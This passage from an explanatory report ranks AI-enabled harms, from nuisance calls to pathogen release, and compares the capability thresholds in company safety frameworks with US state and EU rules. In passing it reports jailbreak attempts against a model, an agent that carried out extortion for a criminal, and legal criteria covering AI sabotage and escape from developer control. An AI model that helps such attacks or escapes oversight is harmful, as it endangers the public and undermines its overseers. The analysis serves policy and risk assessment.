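The table lists the five threats separately, but one often leads to another. A robocall can confirm that a number works, which helps a scammer choose whom to ring. A phone scammer can trick an employee into giving away a password, which lets an intruder into the company's network. The intruder can then steal data (C) or shut down systems (D), and stolen personal records make the next scam more convincing.

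Stolen credentials are the best-documented link. According to Anthropic, most break-ins by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates began with them, and the intruders also used phone calls and fake messages to get employees to let them in. One intruder broke into a software company and took data from thousands of its customers. In another case, a stolen key to an AI service was used to run attacks on other organisations for about three weeks, at the key owner's expense.

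The full cost of a small harm therefore includes its share of what follows:

full expected harm = direct harm + (chance that it leads to a larger harm × size of the larger harm)

Suppose that replacing a stolen password costs a company $200, and that one stolen password in 500 leads to a data theft costing $5 million. The expected harm per stolen password is $200 plus $10,000, so 98% of it comes from a data theft that usually doesn't happen. A ranking based only on the $200 would put stolen passwords near the bottom.

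This can lead to double counting. If the $5 million is already part of the total for C, adding it to the cost of phone scams would overstate the cost of crime. A total should include each loss once, where it happens. When choosing defences, though, it makes sense to credit a measure with everything it prevents. If a single $10 million programme to remove old accounts and install overdue fixes prevented 5% of C and 10% of D, it would avert $66 million of harm, or $6.60 per dollar, which is better than any entry in the table.

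E is less closely connected to the others, since stolen passwords don't give anyone laboratory skills. But a more capable AI model could make C, D and E more likely at the same time. An organisation that treats them as independent will underestimate the chance of several happening in the same year.

### A checklist for judging someone else's ranking

1. Find out which rule produced the order. A list of "top risks" may rank severity, likelihood, expected harm or public concern, and many lists don't specify.
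2. Check that every entry covers the same period, the same population and the same kind of unit.
3. Split the broadest category and merge the narrowest ones, then see whether the order changes.
4. Ask whether the evidence for each threat reaches plausibility, performance or observed use, the three stages proposed by Goldstein and Sastry. A threat with no observed cases can still deserve a high rank, but the author should explain why.
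5. Look for a comparison with what would happen without AI, and check that it applies to every threat on the list.
6. Convert colours, levels and scores back into deaths or dollars. Two "high" risks may differ by a factor of 1,000.
7. Recalculate the order with the lowest and highest plausible estimates. Threats that swap places are effectively tied.
8. Look for harms that have no price, especially those that governments commit.
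9. Check whether the ranking includes the later harms that a threat makes possible, and whether it counts any of them twice.
10. Find out who made the ranking and what they wanted from it. Goldstein and Sastry warn that employees who believe their company wants to release a product may play down its risks. A security firm or a campaign group may have the opposite incentive.

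## How companies and governments rank these harms, and the dispute over priorities

AI companies and governments have already ranked many of these harms, though they seldom describe it that way. A company gives a harm high priority when it promises to hold back any model that could cause it until strong protections are in place, and lower priority when it only forbids the use in its terms of service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a document that makes this distinction. All three give pathogens high priority and nuisance calls lower priority, but they disagree about cyber attacks and manipulation.

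### Capability thresholds at three companies

A *capability threshold* describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. When a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A risk has to meet five criteria to get one:

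- *Plausible*: someone can trace how advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests can track the relevant ability.
- *Severe*: the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- *Net new*: nobody could have caused the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

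A cloned-voice scam fails the criteria mainly because it is not severe enough. The experiment with 4,100 listeners showed that it is measurable, and it might count as net new because AI lowers the cost of each call. The last criterion also makes slow harms less likely to qualify, since there is usually time to respond to a problem that builds up over years.

Each area has a lower threshold, "High", and an upper one, "Critical". At High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical for cyber attacks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, strengthened its protections,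 and planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first.

OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it instead uses written rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objected that the company was downgrading or excluding key risks. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

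Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes manipulation alongside cyber attacks and CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The company calls the manipulation threshold exploratory, and argues that such harm develops more slowly and that society has ways to resist it. All the framework's thresholds depend on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale", but the framework doesn't define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars. In April 2026 the company added a lower threshold for CBRN attacks that would do significant but not severe harm, though there is no equivalent for cyber attacks or manipulation.

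Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research. It has none for cyber attacks, fraud or manipulation, and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on how AI affects society. Anthropic bans accounts for cyber crime, but it has not put in writing what level of cyber ability in a model would require it to do more. The lack of a cyber threshold is the largest difference between the three companies, because OpenAI considers its model to have reached the top of its cyber scale.

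The companies also use different baselines to measure what AI adds. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's higher biological threshold uses the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline helps keep gradual increases in risk from going unnoticed. If each new model made an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, no single release would look alarming, but after five releases the attack would be about 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

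Google DeepMind partly gives up this advantage later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may then consider that other companies' models are just as capable and less protected, so its own release adds little risk. This can be true of any one release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard. Anthropic also allows such arguments, but any decision in which they play a major role needs approval from its board and an independent trust.

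Anthropic's early policy was stricter on this point. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It reasons that if one careful developer paused, the others might determine how fast the industry moves.

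### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic's lower threshold concerns weapons that already exist. A model reaches it by significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. To reach it, a model would have to replace, from design to deployment, a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit from a pool of a few hundred. The lower threshold mostly concerns how many people could attempt threat E, and the higher one how much harm an attempt could do.

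In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

The November judgement is consistent with Anthropic's statement that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, because a model can beat experts at several tasks and still be unable to replace a leading specialist for a whole project. This difference makes the threshold hard to test. Nobody can safely run the complete project, so the company has to infer the answer from separate tasks, much as researchers did in the laboratory trial with novices.

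The threshold has also changed. An earlier version referred to help for moderately resourced state programmes, and Anthropic (2026) revised the wording in May to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording may well be an improvement, but a model below the threshold in November did not necessarily pass the same test as one below it a year earlier.

If a model crossed Anthropic's higher threshold, the company would continue development. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats early. OpenAI would halt development at its Critical threshold for biology until it had specified adequate safeguards. That threshold also covers a model connected to laboratory equipment that completes all the work on a dangerous biological agent without human help, a case Anthropic's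 threshold does not mention.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

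- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people. Later amendments matched the definition to California's, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Both states require developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but neither prescribes particular safeguards, so the companies' own thresholds still determine most of what they do.

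The limits for deaths and property damage in these laws are much closer in value than those at the top of the MIT scale. At $14.2 million per life, 50 deaths come to $710 million, not far below the $1 billion limit for property damage.

The legal limits are far lower than OpenAI's own. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires 40 times as many victims or 200 times as much money. OpenAI (2026) therefore published a second document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the requirements in California and the EU. An attack on a hospital group that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under this framework but would not meet OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. Anthropic also handles California's definition separately, and its main policy describes catastrophic risk without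 numbers, using phrases such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

The EU's code of practice sets no numerical threshold for harm. Every company that signs it must assess four risks: CBRN threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Companies must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This makes the code the only one of these texts where a surveillance platform like the one in Mali obviously fits, since such a platform might never kill 50 people in one incident or destroy any property. The drawback of this flexibility is that two companies can disagree about whether a harm is large enough to count.

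Here is where the five threats fall. "General rules" means usage policies and other ordinary safety measures, with no capability threshold.

| Threat | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unwanted calls | General rules | General rules | General rules | Outside | Outside |
| B: cloned-voice scam | General rules | General rules | General rules, unless manipulation does severe harm | Counts as theft, but far too small | Arguably manipulation, if it targets large populations |
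| C: data theft and extortion | Cyber threshold | General rules | Cyber threshold | Counts as a cyber attack or extortion, but usually too small | Cyber offence, if large-scale |
| D: attack on an essential service | Cyber threshold | General rules | Cyber threshold | Inside, above 50 casualties or $1 billion | Cyber offence |
| E: release of a pathogen | Biological threshold | Two biological thresholds | CBRN thresholds | Inside, above the same limits | CBRN |

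Rules written for worse harms also help protect against Threat C. OpenAI's cyber safeguards depend on what a model can do, so a model that refuses to help break into a power company will probably also refuse to help break into a dentist's office. The state laws instead consider the size of the loss. In the extortion case of August 2025, the demands came to at most about $8.5 million, and the criminal made enough of the decisions that the agent probably acted with meaningful human oversight.

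### Why thousands of scams never become one catastrophe

California's definition includes theft by false pretences, which covers scams, but it excludes threat B because the loss must come from a single incident. At the FBI's average of about $40,000 per AI-related complaint, a scam would need about 25,000 victims to reach $1 billion, more than the total number of AI-related complaints for 2025.

If the $1 billion limit applied to yearly losses, scams would exceed it under both estimates that include unreported losses, the more cautious of which is $1.3 billion. Reported losses alone, at $893 million, fall just short. Scams therefore fall outside the definition because the law counts each one separately.

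Lawmakers have good reasons to count this way. Investigators can establish whether a model contributed to one event, but thousands of scams involve different gangs, tools and companies, and many would have happened anyway. Counting yearly totals would also classify almost any popular technology as a catastrophic risk. Criminals use email and telephones for more than $1 billion of fraud a year, but few people think telephone companies should have to plan for that fraud as they would for an epidemic.

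The weak point is the word "incident", because if one gang runs one agent that deceives thousands of people from the same script, the whole campaign could reasonably count as one incident. Even then, few campaigns would come close to the limit. On the most pessimistic assumptions used earlier, the dating-app network of April 2026 would have taken about $50 million, a twentieth of the limit. A better remedy might be to require AI companies to report yearly totals for fraud on their services, without calling it catastrophic, so that regulators could at least see whether the total was growing.

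### Catastrophes first

Supporters of putting catastrophes first argue mainly that the damage can't be undone. A bank that misjudges a scam can change its checks next month and see whether losses fall, but a country that misjudges an epidemic can't go back and respond differently. They say safeguards against such events therefore have to be in place before there is evidence of harm. OpenAI accepts this when it writes that entirely new risks may need significant safeguards even if the harm has never happened.

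They can add that people already work on the milder harms. Banks lose money and customers to fraud, so they would fight it even if no AI company did. Hardly anyone loses business now because a pathogen might escape in the future, so an extra dollar or investigator may achieve more against that risk.

Critics reply that this argument relies too much on the size of the imagined disaster. Estimates of the chance of a release vary so widely that people could justify almost any budget by choosing a number near the top of the range. They can also multiply a tiny chance by an enormous loss to make the same case for disasters with no evidence behind them. Criteria like OpenAI's partly address this objection, because they set no threshold for a risk without a traceable cause or a measurable ability. However, they don't specify how much to spend on the risks that qualify.

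Harms short of catastrophe can also be irreversible. An 80-year-old woman who loses her savings will not earn them back. Someone who puts catastrophes first because they are irreversible can reply that society recovers from her loss, whereas it might not recover from a million deaths. This is a sound reason for a government to treat the two differently, but it will not persuade someone who judges harms by how bad things get for each person.

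### Present harms first

In March 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to a call for a pause in AI development by arguing that AI's harms are "real and present" and that talk of a future apocalypse distracts from them. Their examples included exploited workers and a flood of synthetic media, but the argument extends easily to scams.

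One argument for giving priority to scams is that the harm is certain. Somebody will lose money to a cloned-voice scam this week, and a defence that works will show results within a year, whereas money spent on preventing a rare disaster can be wasted for decades without anyone finding out. Another argument is fairness. Lower-income Americans are more likely than richer ones to have lost money to online scams, and they have less to fall back on. They also have less influence over AI companies' priorities than the governments and experts who worry about pathogens.

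The argument that scams should come first because their losses are certain is weaker than it looks for decisions about AI, since it is uncertain how much AI added to those losses. The argument from fairness does not clearly favour putting scams first either, because people without savings, good insurance or a job they can do from home are also badly placed in an epidemic or when the local hospital shuts down.

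*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain. Reading about existential risks made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms. This answers the claim about public opinion but not the one about budgets, because an investigator reviewing biology requests still has less time for fraud cases.

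### Small harms that combine

Both positions assume that an event is either catastrophic or not. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rejects this assumption in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025). Besides a single decisive disaster, Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative path, where lesser harms such as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust gradually weaken a society until an otherwise manageable shock causes it to collapse.

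Even nuisance calls could contribute. If A makes people stop answering unknown numbers, a health department tracing the contacts of infected people during E will reach fewer of them. If C and D have exhausted a hospital's money and computer staff, it will cope less well with a rush of patients.

Suppose, for example, that a country suffers ten serious shocks in a decade, and each has a 1% chance of growing into a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 10%. If years of smaller attacks have weakened the country's defences so that each shock has a 3% chance, the figure rises to 26%. The smaller attacks would account for most of the decade's risk, although none of them would have met a threshold.

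The main difficulty with the accumulation view is that the 3% is invented. Almost any harm could weaken a society a little, so the view does little to help rank harms unless someone can measure the effect. Repeated attacks can also make a society stronger, for example by pushing banks to check unusual transfers and hospitals to keep better backups. Americans receive more than 50 billion robocalls a year, which have made them warier of the phone but have not visibly brought the country closer to collapse.

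The view is most useful as a criticism of the thresholds. A limit set per incident can't account for harm that accumulates across incidents, and OpenAI's preference for instantaneous or irremediable harms largely excludes it. The EU code comes closest to covering it, because companies are supposed to consider whether a risk could compound or cascade. A practical response would be to look for specific links, such as unanswered calls from health departments, and fix those first.

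### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of this dispute is about facts that further research could at least partly settle. People disagree about how likely a pathogen release is, how much AI adds to that risk, whether scams and cyber attacks weaken defences against larger shocks, and whether work on one harm takes resources from work on another. Better laboratory trials would narrow the disagreement on the first two questions. A study of how many people ignore calls from their doctor would help with the third.

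Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose one programme would certainly save 100 lives a year, and another at the same cost would cut the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by 1 in 5,000, which saves 200 lives a year on average. Someone who prefers the first programme because they doubt the 1 in 5,000 figure disagrees about a fact. If they accept the figure and still prefer the first programme, they are giving extra weight to certainty, which is a value judgement. People also make value judgements when they give more weight to losses by the poor, count foreigners' deaths equally, or treat the end of a society as worse than the sum of its members' deaths.

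It helps to ask each side what evidence would change its mind. If ten years of trials found that AI gave no benefit in the laboratory, someone who still put catastrophes first would no longer be arguing from expected harm. The same would be true of someone who still put present harms first after the trials found a large benefit.

### Safeguards that serve more than one level

Some protections, such as resistance to manipulation by users, make the choice less urgent because they work against several threats at once. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk a model into forbidden cyber work, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Attackers usually need the same kinds of help to steal data as to shut down a service, so this resistance protects against both C and D. But even with a 91.5% refusal rate, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting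 through at least once if attempts were independent, so the company also has to notice repeated attempts and close the account.

Monitoring accounts can in principle help against all five threats, because the same team can look for bulk calling, extortion and suspicious biology requests. Protecting a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, is similarly broad. Google DeepMind notes that anyone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards, and after that the company's rules no longer restrict the model's use for scams or pathogens. Other measures address only one level of harm, such as screening DNA orders to prevent biological misuse or having banks check large transfers to prevent scams.

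Even the shared safeguards do not protect equally against every level of harm. A scam script needs only a modest model, which a gang can download and run without supervision. The most dangerous biological work may need the strongest models, which only a few companies have. Those companies can therefore do the most about level E, while phone companies, banks and regulators can do more about levels A and B. An AI company that puts pathogens first and a telephone regulator that puts calls first may both be right.

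This division of labour leaves a gap when agents place calls through an AI company's own service. The phone network's signature system can't detect that an AI is speaking. The company running the agent can see it dial thousands of strangers, but no capability threshold requires the company to check for this.
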